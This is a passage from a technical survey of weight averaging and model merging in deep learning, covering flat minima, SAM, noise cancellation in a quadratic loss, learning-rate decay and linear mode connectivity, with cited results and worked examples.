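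SWAD averages the weights from every training step instead of every epoch. It starts when the validation loss first stops improving and ends when that loss has clearly risen, to leave out overfitted weights. Cha and colleagues tested the flatness of its solutions on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by moving the weights in 100 random directions at each of several distances. In every experiment, the loss rose less around the SWAD solution than around the solutions from ordinary training or SWA.

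SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy across the five DomainBed collections, against a published 63.3% for ordinary training. Some of that 3.6-point gain came from training longer. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on DomainNet, the largest collection, which raised ordinary training there from 40.9% to 44.0%. When they reran the baseline, it averaged 64.2% across the five collections, which reduces SWAD's gain to 2.7 points.

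"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" also tests whether SWAD is just a better training method in general. Mixup and CutMix, which blend training images together, raised accuracy on familiar PACS domains but lowered it on unfamiliar ones. SWAD raised accuracy on familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.7% and on unfamiliar ones from 85.3% to 87.1%. This shows that SWAD does something the blending methods do not, which could be either flattening or reducing variance.

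Ramé and colleagues object that the bound adds flatness and domain divergence together. Extra flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is small or large, so the bound doesn't explain why averaging would help more under shift, as it did for the model soups. Cha and colleagues also assumed that the correct answer for each input is the same in every domain, which rules out cases like ColoredMNIST, where averaging failed.

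### Seeking flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can be used to test the explanation because it is designed to find flat minima without averaging. The goal is to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

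Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared ordinary training, SWA, SAM and the average of checkpoints from a SAM run on 42 tasks. They chose SWA's starting time and SAM's distance ρ on validation data, and repeated each experiment at least three times. For two of the tasks they also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction:

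| | CIFAR-100: curvature | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Code summaries: curvature | Code summaries: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 673 | 80.93% | 16.65 | 15.73% |
| SWA | 265 | 82.55% | 16.79 | 16.56% |
| SAM | 237 | 82.75% | 11.31 | 16.30% |
| SAM with averaging | 117 | 83.17% | 9.96 | 16.83% |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions scored better. On the code task, SWA did not change the curvature, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but still improved the score more than SAM did. That eigenvalue measures curvature in only one direction, though. On the line between the ordinary and SWA solutions, the ordinary one was again closer to a steep rise in loss, so SWA may have found a kind of flatness that the eigenvalue does not measure.

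Neither method won overall in the wider comparison. SAM did best on seven of the ten language tasks, while SWA did best on none and made four worse. On the 12 graph tasks, which involve data such as networks of molecules or citations, Kaddour and colleagues counted ten improvements from SWA and four from SAM. If both methods worked only by flattening the solution, we would expect them to succeed on more of the same tasks. SWA also stayed in the same basin as ordinary training, while a high barrier separated the SAM solution from that basin.

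SAM does worse on the domain-shift benchmarks, which Kaddour and colleagues left out. In the SWAD experiments, SAM alone raised the DomainBed average from 63.3% to 64.5%. But applying SWAD to the flatter SAM runs gave 65.5%, lower than the 66.9% it gave with ordinary runs.

Ramé and colleagues found the same thing on OfficeHome's artworks. SAM raised a single model's accuracy from 62.9% to 63.5%, but lowered the average of 20 runs from 67.3% to 66.7%. They also found that SAM and averaging weights along a single run gave about equally flat solutions, on both the training and the test domains, but averaging was more accurate. Combining the two gave the flattest solution, but it was no more accurate than averaging alone.

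The differences of about half a point are close to the variation between runs, but the SWAD result is larger and in the same direction. Ramé and colleagues also found that checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than those from an ordinary run. Cha and colleagues had already guessed that SAM reduces the diversity that averaging needs.

### The rescaling objection and the replies

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes an older objection to using flatness as an explanation at all. Rescaling a network's weights can change the flatness without changing the network's output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying the weights before a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights after it by the same number leaves every output the same.

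The toy network f(x) = b·a·x has the same property. Suppose it should return 1 when x = 1, so the squared-error loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and both have zero loss. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to a and b are 2b² and 2a², which add up to 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature of a ReLU network as high as we like. If flatness instead means the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat.

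This rules out raw curvature as a general measure of how well a network will do on new data. It is less of a problem when comparing an average with its own members, which usually start from the same weights and probably have similar scales.

One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot affect. Adaptive sharpness does this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the toy example, this multiplies the two second derivatives by a² and b², so each becomes 2a²b² and their sum is 4 in both settings. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues instead that some generalisation bounds combine sharpness with the size of the weights, and that a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

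Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all rescaled versions of a network as one point and measures the curvature there. If a network fits its training data exactly, and small deviations from it do not grow on average during training, this curvature is at most 2 × batch size / learning rate. Under further assumptions about the data, lower curvature gives a tighter bound on test error. The flatness argument therefore has a mathematically sound version, though it concerns single networks and not averages.

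Removing the scaling problem has not made flatness a good predictor. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness in the 72 CLIP models from the *Model soups* experiment. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate models on ImageNet, and the sharper models tended to do better on three of the shifted test sets. This is probably because a low learning rate tends to produce a sharper model but also preserves more of the features that CLIP learned from its much larger pretraining data.

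Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked at 50 fine-tunings of BERT, a language model, that differed only in random seed. The models' error ranged from 45% to 95% on one difficult test set, yet the rank correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test. These comparisons are between separate models, so an average could still benefit from being flatter than the models it combines. But we can't support that claim by assuming that flatter models are generally better.

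Theory doesn't supply such a rule either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that flatness guarantees good generalisation for some two-layer networks, while for others some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. For some of these other networks, methods like SAM still find solutions that generalise well, so they must be doing something besides finding flat solutions. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs problems, even with convex losses, in which flat solutions generalise badly and sharp ones generalise perfectly.

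### Optimiser settings and merging gains

The learning rate also affects how much averaging helps. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, trained pairs of networks that shared the early part of their training and then separated. They found that several settings act mainly through one quantity, the effective noise scale:

```
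noise scale  ∝  learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum))  ×  gradient variance
```

Momentum is the fraction of past updates that carries over into the next one, and data augmentation affects the gradient variance. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise scale unchanged. When the researchers plotted the gain from averaging against the noise scale, the curves lined up, and the gain rose to a peak and then fell. They saw no clear pattern when they plotted the gain against learning rate or batch size alone.

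On CIFAR-100, pairs of models trained at a learning rate of 0.2 had a median gain of 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01, although the individual models were about equally accurate. The gain was about one point with a batch size of 16 and almost zero with a batch size of 256. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also increased the gain, but only in networks with normalisation layers, where it keeps the effective learning rate from falling.

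Flatness could explain these results, since more noise often leads to flatter minima, but Zhang and colleagues also found larger gains from averaging in sharper regions. When they fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, the lowest learning rate left the models in a flatter region, but the gain from averaging was only a quarter of that at the highest rate. The best merged model came from a rate in between, because the highest rate made the individual models worse. For networks trained from scratch, higher rates increased the gain from plain averaging but led to a sharper surface when the researchers varied the scale of the task vectors.

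One reason is that averaging reduces loss more when the models differ along steeper directions. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows this for a loss surface that is an exact quadratic bowl. Zhang and colleagues also found that higher learning rates made the two networks' internal features less alike. Under the ensemble explanation, less similar features should accompany larger gains.

Recent attempts to predict which models merge well have found other signals. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested 28 measures on 190 pairs of image models fine-tuned for different tasks, using five merging methods. The most consistent signal was the similarity of the two models' gradients. None of the 28 measured curvature or flatness, so the result isn't evidence for or against either. *Will it Merge?* (2026) points to how well the base model did the task before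 fine-tuning.

*CABS+* (2026) reports a peak like the one Zhang and colleagues found. Merged accuracy was 80.11% when the members had trained for one epoch, 81.30% for three and 80.45% for ten. It also rose and then fell as the learning rate increased. Flatness is still a design goal, though, and *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) presents a merging method designed explicitly to find flatter solutions.

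### Cause, condition or by-product

Averaging can make a model flatter even if flatness contributes nothing to the gain on test data. When the averaged models lie around the edge of a convex low-loss region, their average lies inside it, where the weights can change more before the loss rises.

For averaging to work, the loss has to stay low on the line between the models being averaged. It can rise steeply in other directions, so the models don't need to be in flat regions. For example, the checkpoints that SWA combines are close to steep slopes, and they average well.

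The case that flatness causes the gain is strongest for checkpoints from a single run, where an interior point has some protection against a mismatch between training and test loss. The case is much weaker for soups of separate runs under distribution shift, because making the members flatter with SAM made their average worse. But SAM also makes the members more alike, and this loss of diversity could hide a small benefit from flatness. Still, the evidence so far suggests that flatness is mostly a by-product of averaging and at most a partial cause of the gain.

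## The case that averaging cancels training noise

Checkpoints from a single run average well even though they make similar errors, and flatter minima explain at most part of the gain. A simpler explanation is that averaging partly cancels the noise from random training batches. The last few batches before each checkpoint push its weights off course, and if these pushes point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. The average then lies nearer the bottom of the loss surface than a typical checkpoint does. This explanation doesn't need an ensemble or a mismatch between training and test data, because it involves only the positions of the weights and the loss there.

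The idea is older than deep learning. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* traces it to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990), who both worked on stochastic approximation, the problem of finding a solution from noisy measurements. Researchers still call the method Polyak–Ruppert averaging.

### Expected loss in a quadratic bowl

Near a minimum θ*, a quadratic bowl approximates the loss:

```
L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)
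```

Here H is the Hessian of the loss, not of the network's output as in the ensemble expansion. The second term is the excess loss. Suppose we repeat the training many times with different random batches, and each time keep either one checkpoint or an average of several. The weights we keep have a mean μ and a covariance Σ across these repetitions, and:

```
expected excess loss = ½ (μ − θ*)ᵀ H (μ − θ*)  +  ½ trace(HΣ)
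```

We can derive this by writing the distance from the minimum as (μ − θ*) plus a random deviation from μ, then multiplying out. The cross terms vanish because the deviations average to zero, which leaves two terms. The first is half the squared distance from the mean weights to the minimum, weighted by curvature (the squared H-norm). The second is the loss added by the noise, which is half the sum of curvature times variance over the principal directions of the bowl.

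If M checkpoints have the same mean and independent noise of the same size, averaging them leaves the first term unchanged and divides the second by M. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) assumes this independence to justify averaging checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run are usually correlated, though, which makes averaging less effective.

A bowl with one weight x and loss ½hx² shows by how much. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, write a training step with learning rate η and gradient noise ξ of variance σ² as:

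```
new x = (1 − ηh) × old x − ηξ
```

Each step shrinks the old deviation and adds a new one. The two effects balance when the variance of x is ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)). With h = 1, η = 0.5 and σ² = 3, the variance is 1, so the expected excess loss of one checkpoint is 0.5. Each step keeps half of the old deviation, so the correlation between checkpoints is 1/2 after one step, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three.

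Averaging four consecutive checkpoints reduces the noise variance from 1 to about 0.516. Squaring the mean of their noise gives 16 products, each divided by 16. In expectation, four of these products equal 1, six equal 1/2, four equal 1/4 and two equal 1/8, so the variance is 8.25/16.

| Weights kept | Variance | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of four independent checkpoints | 0.25 | 0.125 |
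| Mean of four checkpoints, one step apart | 0.516 | 0.258 |
| Mean of four checkpoints, four steps apart | 0.274 | 0.137 |

Averaging four consecutive checkpoints therefore reduces noise about as much as averaging two independent ones. In flatter directions the correlation lasts much longer. If ηh is 0.01, 37% of a deviation remains after 100 steps, which is a reason to space checkpoints widely.

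Wide spacing has a drawback if training is still making progress, because older checkpoints pull the average back. Suppose h = 1, the expected positions of four checkpoints are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their noise is independent with variance 1. The last checkpoint has an expected excess loss of 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52. The average has an expected position of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its expected excess loss is only 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. But if the noise variance is 0.04, averaging raises the expected excess loss from 0.04 to 0.13.

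### How this differs from ensembles and flatness

If the loss is an exact quadratic bowl, its curvature is the same everywhere, so the averaged model is in no flatter a region than its members. It still has a lower expected loss than they do, so cancelling noise is a different mechanism from finding a flat minimum.

The noise explanation is harder to separate from the ensemble explanation. If a network's output is linear in its weights and the loss is half the squared error, trace(HΣ) equals the variance of the network's predictions, averaged over inputs. The second term is then the same variance that an output ensemble reduces, so the two explanations describe the same calculation. They can only differ to the extent that the network is not linear in its weights or the loss is not squared error.

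### How far the bowl picture holds

Real loss surfaces are not quadratic. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a language model with 150 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training, continued from each one on a quadratic approximation of the loss, and measured how long the approximation predicted the real run's fall in loss to within 10%.

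With a batch size of 64, the approximation from the halfway checkpoint failed almost immediately. It held for a further 5.2% of training from the 80% checkpoint and 8.4% from the 90% checkpoint. The approximation is always bowl-shaped because it leaves out the part of the Hessian that can curve downwards. It works well near the end of pretraining, where developers usually average checkpoints, but poorly in the first half.

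Hu and colleagues show that averaging can miss the minimum when the loss rises more steeply on one side of it than the other. Noise carries the weights further out on the gentle side, so their mean is not at the minimum. Averaging more checkpoints brings the result closer to that mean but does not make it converge to the minimum. A lower learning rate reduces this error because the weights stray less.

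The noise also depends on the batch size. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019), the noise term of the bowl model is inversely proportional to batch size, so averaging has little noise to remove when batches are large. This fits the small gains from averaging image classifiers trained with large batches.

### Why averaging resembles a lower learning rate

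When the learning rate η is small, the variance in the one-dimensional bowl is about ησ²/2h. Either halving the learning rate or averaging two independent checkpoints halves this variance. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) derives this equivalence and confirms on ImageNet that averaging two checkpoints many steps apart improves accuracy considerably.

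Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive a more detailed correspondence. Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the updates that training subtracts from the weights between four successive checkpoints:

```
θ₁ = θ₀ − u₁
θ₂ = θ₀ − u₁ − u₂
θ₃ = θ₀ − u₁ − u₂ − u₃

mean of θ₀ to θ₃ = θ₀ − ¾ u₁ − ½ u₂ − ¼ u₃
```

Averaging the four checkpoints gives later updates less weight, because the first update appears in three of them and the last in only one. This weighting falls linearly, as the learning rate does under linear decay.

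Averaging checkpoints in unequal shares can copy other schedules. If the three updates are to have weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, checkpoint 3 gets a share of w₃ in the average, checkpoint 2 gets w₂ − w₃, checkpoint 1 gets w₁ − w₂, and checkpoint 0 gets 1 − w₁. For update weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the shares of checkpoints 0 to 3 are 0, ½, ¼ and ¼.

The algebra is exact, but averaging is not exactly equivalent to learning rate decay. Averaging reweights the updates from a run whose learning rate stayed high. If the learning rate had fallen, the run would have visited different weights and computed different updates there.

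### Does averaging replace learning-rate decay?

If averaging and lowering the learning rate remove the same noise, averaging should help most while the learning rate is still high and add little once it has fallen to zero. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* tested this on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. The tasks included translation, speech recognition and medical image reconstruction. The paper compared runs of a well-tuned optimiser, in which the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, with the same runs plus an average of recent checkpoints.

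Averaged models needed, on average, 78% as many steps as ordinary ones to reach the target scores, which would save about 15% of the computing time for the whole benchmark. The final scores improved only slightly. In tests on one speech model, averaging helped substantially when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only a little, but when the rate fell to zero, the averaged and ordinary models ended up almost equally good.

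The noise explanation predicts this pattern. It also explains the faster training, since an average taken partway through a long run scored about as well as a shorter run whose learning rate had already fallen. But averaging could not entirely replace lowering the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the averaged models did worse than unaveraged models trained with a falling rate on every task except image reconstruction, where the results varied a lot between runs.

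Averaging has worked better in language models. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters at a constant learning rate, keeping a moving average of the weights over a window that grew with the length of the run. They compared this average with separate runs that used cosine learning-rate schedules, each tuned for its own duration. The smaller model trained on up to 32 times the usual budget of about 20 tokens per parameter. With settings chosen at 4 times that budget, its averaged weights never had a loss more than 0.0051 above that of the cosine runs between 4 and 32 times the budget. The larger model's average beat the cosine runs at every duration tested from 4 to 16 times the budget.

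The growing window may explain some of the difference from AlgoPerf, though the models and tasks also differed. The team repeated the experiment on the smaller model with a batch size of 4,096 instead of 256. Averaging with a constant learning rate then generally beat cosine decay at all but the shortest duration. The larger batch left little noise to remove, so lowering the learning rate mainly slowed progress.

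### Merging in place of decay in a large run

Tian and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger language model, with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then split the run into two branches and trained each on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. They lowered the learning rate in one branch. In the other, they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints, which they saved every 25 billion tokens.

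The averaged model scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the decayed model. After identical supervised fine-tuning, they scored 64.07 and 62.90. In each case the team reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, which could favour the branch with more versions to choose from.

The noise explanation accounts for only part of this result. The averaged model had a higher language-modelling loss than the decayed one, 0.697 compared with 0.675, so its advantage cannot have come from reducing that loss further. On ordinary pretraining data, averages of four checkpoints only roughly matched full decay runs started at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. The clear advantage appeared after the switch to high-quality data, and Tian and colleagues interpret it as better generalisation.

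They also tried averaging checkpoints from within a decay phase and found no improvement, which suggests that decay had already had the same effect. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that adding a moving average improved decayed versions of an image generator with 675 million parameters. They lowered its learning rate to 1% of the starting value from five different points in training, and the moving average improved all five resulting models. They measured image quality by FID, for which lower is better. In the branch that ended at 400,000 steps, the moving average reduced FID from 9.49 to 9.12. A moving average at a constant learning rate gave 9.21.

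The bowl formula allows both results, because whether averaging helps after decay depends on how much noise remains and how far the older checkpoints lag behind.

### Choosing the schedule and the average together

The same trade-off suggests that a developer who plans to average should lower the learning rate less. The mean of the checkpoints just before and just after a single step lies halfway along that step, so the best step size for the mean is twice the best step size for the last checkpoint. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) derives this result and tests the general prediction on a language model with 286 million parameters.

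They trained the model for 3,000 steps with five data orders, lowering the learning rate to 5%, 10% or 15% of its peak. They kept either the last checkpoint or a weighted average of the last checkpoint (45%) and the mean of the last eight (55%), which were saved 32 steps apart. They measured bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better.

| | Change when the final learning rate rises from 5% to 15% of peak |
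|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 0.0038 worse |
| Mixture with the mean | 0.0008 better |

The second effect is barely larger than its margin of error, but the difference between the two effects was positive for all five data orders. The difference was also positive, though smaller, with a different optimiser. The best share for the mean rose from 40% to 55% to 70% as the final learning rate increased, as expected if a higher rate leaves more noise to cancel.

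At the 5% setting, the plain mean of all eight checkpoints was 0.0007 worse than the last checkpoint, while the mixture was 0.0007 better. Lag explains why a partial average can beat both the full average and the last checkpoint. The gains are small throughout. On a larger model, the full recipe improved the score by 0.0007 over three runs.

In *Training for the Model You Return*, Au and Block (2026) start from the quadratic bowl and derive a method that changes the training itself, pulling the current weights towards their moving average. When they fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the method gave a lower validation loss than ordinary training or a moving average, even though both of those used their best decay schedules and the new method used a constant learning rate.

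### Steadier benchmark scores

Noise in the weights should also make benchmark scores fluctuate during training. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the order of the scores followed the order of the checkpoints in a pretraining run. Averaging the last four checkpoints raised this rank correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On the reading test RACE, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75. Some of the increase may arise simply because neighbouring averages can share checkpoints and so tend to have similar scores.

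In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) compared averaging checkpoint weights with an output ensemble, which takes a majority vote over the checkpoints' outputs. They applied both methods to the most recent 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Task performance was not consistently more stable in larger models than in smaller ones.

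Both methods reduced the fluctuations, and averaging tended to raise the mean score more, especially over longer windows. For the 13-billion-parameter model, individual checkpoints late in training had a mean score of 0.477 with a standard deviation of 0.006. One of the averages raised the mean to 0.483 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.004.

Nishida and colleagues explain the steadiness with a first-order approximation, in which the averaged model's score equals the mean of the checkpoints' scores. That would smooth the curve without raising it, so the higher mean must come from curvature or other higher-order effects, such as noise cancelling in a bowl-shaped loss. The comparison with majority voting is not strong evidence against the ensemble explanation, because voting ignores how confident each checkpoint is. An ensemble that averaged logits would have matched the theory more closely.

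### Separate runs that have finished training

The noise explanation is weakest for averages of separate runs. If a run lowers its learning rate to zero, its weights stop fluctuating by the end, so averaging its last few checkpoints should achieve little. Yet model soups, which average the weights of finished runs, still gain about three points under distribution shift.

One way to save the explanation is to treat everything that differs between runs as noise. In flat directions, the weights move so slowly that training ends before they reach the minimum, and random events in each run leave them in different places. Averaging the runs cancels some of these differences, and the formula still applies if Σ is the covariance of the weights across runs. This view could also explain larger gains under distribution shift, because a direction that is nearly flat on the training data may be steep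 on the test data.

With that change, though, the noise explanation is hardly an alternative to the ensemble one. The differences between finished runs are also what make their predictions vary, and where the outputs are linear in the weights, the two explanations again give the same formula.

Ramé and colleagues' averages of 60 models did better when the models were trained with a mix of three objectives than when they all used any one of them. Even the broader version of the noise argument doesn't obviously explain this, because more runs of the best training recipe should cancel noise just as well.

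## Linear connectivity as condition and as explanation

The ensemble, flatness and noise explanations apply to networks whose average still works. Averages of separately trained networks usually fail, because the loss rises steeply on the straight line between them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines typically appear when the networks share the early part of their training or when someone rearranges the weights of one network to match the other.

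### How much training two runs must share

Frankle and colleagues measured how much shared training is enough. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and augmentation. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two results. The barrier disappeared if the copies had shared this much of the training:

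| Network | Training images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. To check this, the team gave some of the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were the same as before, so the result depends on the state of the network at the split rather than the training time left.

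Pretraining gives fine-tuned models a long shared start. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* compared pairs of classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with pairs trained from random weights. The pairs trained from random weights had a barrier between them even when both networks started from the same random weights. They also usually ended up much further apart:

| Training images | Distance between two fine-tuned models | Distance between two models trained from scratch |
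|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

On the chest X-rays, the distance between the two networks was not very different for the two pairs, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether two networks are connected. The pairs differed much more in how similar their networks' internal features were. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the first block of layers scored 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.01 for the pair trained from scratch.

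The fine-tuned models also had more mistakes in common. A shared starting point makes networks easier to average, but it removes some of the diversity that an ensemble needs.

### Why the order of neurons matters

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. For example, consider networks with two hidden units that compute f(x) = b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x. Network A uses only the first unit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero. Network B uses only the second, with a₂ = b₂ = 1 and the other weights at zero. Both output x, so averaging their outputs also gives x. Averaging their weights makes all four weights ½, and the resulting network outputs ¼x + ¼x = x/2. If we swap B's units before averaging the weights, B becomes identical to A and the averaged network outputs x.

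Halving every output may not matter much in a classifier, where the largest logit decides the answer. The damage is worse when both networks use both units. Suppose a classifier's two logits should equal its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In network A, the first unit carries x₁ to the first logit and the second carries x₂ to the second logit. In network B, the units' roles are swapped. After averaging, each unit computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 and passes half of that to each logit. Both logits then equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the classifier does no better than chance.

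Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes what a network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^55,109 such orderings for ResNet-50. Training from random weights arrives at one of them by chance. Song and Zheng point out that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same ordering and mostly keep it.

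Ainsworth and colleagues tested a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that the right reordering of units would connect most networks that ordinary training produces. They tried three ways of matching the units of two networks. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the training data. The second uses only the weights to search for the order that brings the two networks closest together. An exact search is computationally infeasible for networks with more than two layers, so this method improves the order one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third learns an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, and it worked slightly better than the others but was much slower.

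All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, matching the weights removed it only for ResNets much wider than the standard size. On ImageNet, the best result reduced the barrier by 67%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) later reported a much bigger drop in performance from this kind of merging than the original experiments had shown.

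Whether the conjectured linear connectivity holds depends on the architecture and on which solutions training reaches. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect, and they could not find reorderings that connect real networks early in training.

### More than reordering in transformers

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have additional symmetries. For example, a transformer computes how much to draw on each earlier token by multiplying "query" vectors by "key" vectors. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the products unchanged. More generally, we can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix if we compensate in the key weights. We can also rotate the internal representation that passes from layer to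 layer if we adjust the weights of every layer that reads from it or writes to it to match.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align separately pretrained models. They first matched the weights, then trained further transformations of both models to lower the loss on the line between them without changing what either model computes. This brought the barrier close to zero on Wikipedia text for language models with 160 million parameters. Small barriers remained for models with billions of parameters. For a large image model, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole line.

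The language model result is strong evidence that much of the barrier between separately pretrained models comes from how their weights represent a function rather than from the function itself. However, finding the right transformation required a search guided by the loss, which plain averaging does not include.

### Wide networks that need no reordering

Reordering neurons appeared to need wide networks because they have more possible orders to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that networks can be averaged without any reordering if they are wide enough. They widened a VGG-11 by a factor of 16 and a ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, and trained two copies of each separately on CIFAR-10. Averaging the weights of each pair gave a network only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the pair's mean accuracy for VGG-11, and 2.7 points less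 for ResNet-20. Accuracy stayed high even when the neurons were shuffled at random before averaging.

The loss initially fell less than expected from the accuracy, because the averaged networks' logits were too small. The researchers corrected this by multiplying all the logits by one constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test set. On the rest of the test set, the loss barriers were 0.066 and 0.087.

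The first two-unit example works the same way. The averaged network outputs x/2, which is the ensemble's output multiplied by a constant. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks approximately follow a general version of this rule. For a network with D layers:

```
merged logits = (1/2)^D × (logits of A + logits of B)
              = logits of the output ensemble / 2^(D − 1)
```

With two layers, the merged model's logits are half the ensemble's, as in the example. If the rule holds exactly, the merged model always chooses the same class as an ensemble that averages logits.

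The rule requires each network to respond weakly to the features the other uses, and a wide network has room for this. It also depends on the weight matrices having low rank, so that each layer uses only a few of the directions available to it. Weakening the weight decay tends to raise the rank, and when the researchers did this, the rule no longer held and averaging failed. They tested only small image datasets, so the result may not carry over to language models.

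Ito and colleagues show that the average of several models can behave like an ensemble of them even when their weights are not close together. The Taylor expansion behind the ensemble explanation guarantees a match when the weights are close, but Ito and colleagues' networks match for a different reason.

### What a zero barrier shows

Ito and colleagues measure the barrier against a weighted mean of the two end losses, giving each network the same share as in the average, so the measure also works for networks of unequal quality. If the barrier is zero, no point on the line has a higher loss than its weighted mean. This rules out a collapse, but it doesn't imply a gain. The loss could be the same everywhere on the line, or convex with its lowest point at one end, as in the earlier example with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. For a convex loss, some point on the line beats both networks only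 if the loss at first falls as we move inwards from each end.

If the loss along the line is quadratic, with a second derivative of h and a distance d between the networks, then:

```
loss at the midpoint = mean loss of the two ends − h d² / 8
```

If h is negative, there is a barrier. If h is zero, there is neither a barrier nor a gain, and if h is positive, the midpoint has a lower loss than the mean of the two networks' losses. For the midpoint to beat the better network, h d²/8 must be more than half the difference between the two losses.

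Song and Zheng use a related bound to explain why a shared start helps. If the curvature never exceeds β in magnitude, the midpoint's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most β d²/8, so a smaller distance gives a tighter bound. But this bound is far too loose to explain why fine-tuned networks have no barrier. The two clip-art models above are 178 apart, so even a β of 1 would allow the loss to rise by almost 4,000, and the curvatures that Kaddour and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 were in the hundreds. Bringing the networks closer also shrinks the possible gain, because d² appears in both formulas.

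Connectivity therefore does not explain why the loss should curve upwards between two trained networks, or why training did not already reach the lower point. A midpoint closer to the centre of the basin could explain a gain only if training tends to stop away from the centre and networks at the centre perform better. The flatness and noise explanations make the same assumptions and give reasons for them. Being in one basin is therefore better seen as a condition for averaging than as another explanation of why it helps.

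Another experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues shows that the gain from merging can be partial even when the barrier is low. They trained two networks on parts of CIFAR-100, each drawn mostly from a different half of the classes. After reordering, the merged model had a lower test loss than either network, but it was not more accurate than both, and the ensemble of their outputs did better.

### The same comparison with and without a shared start

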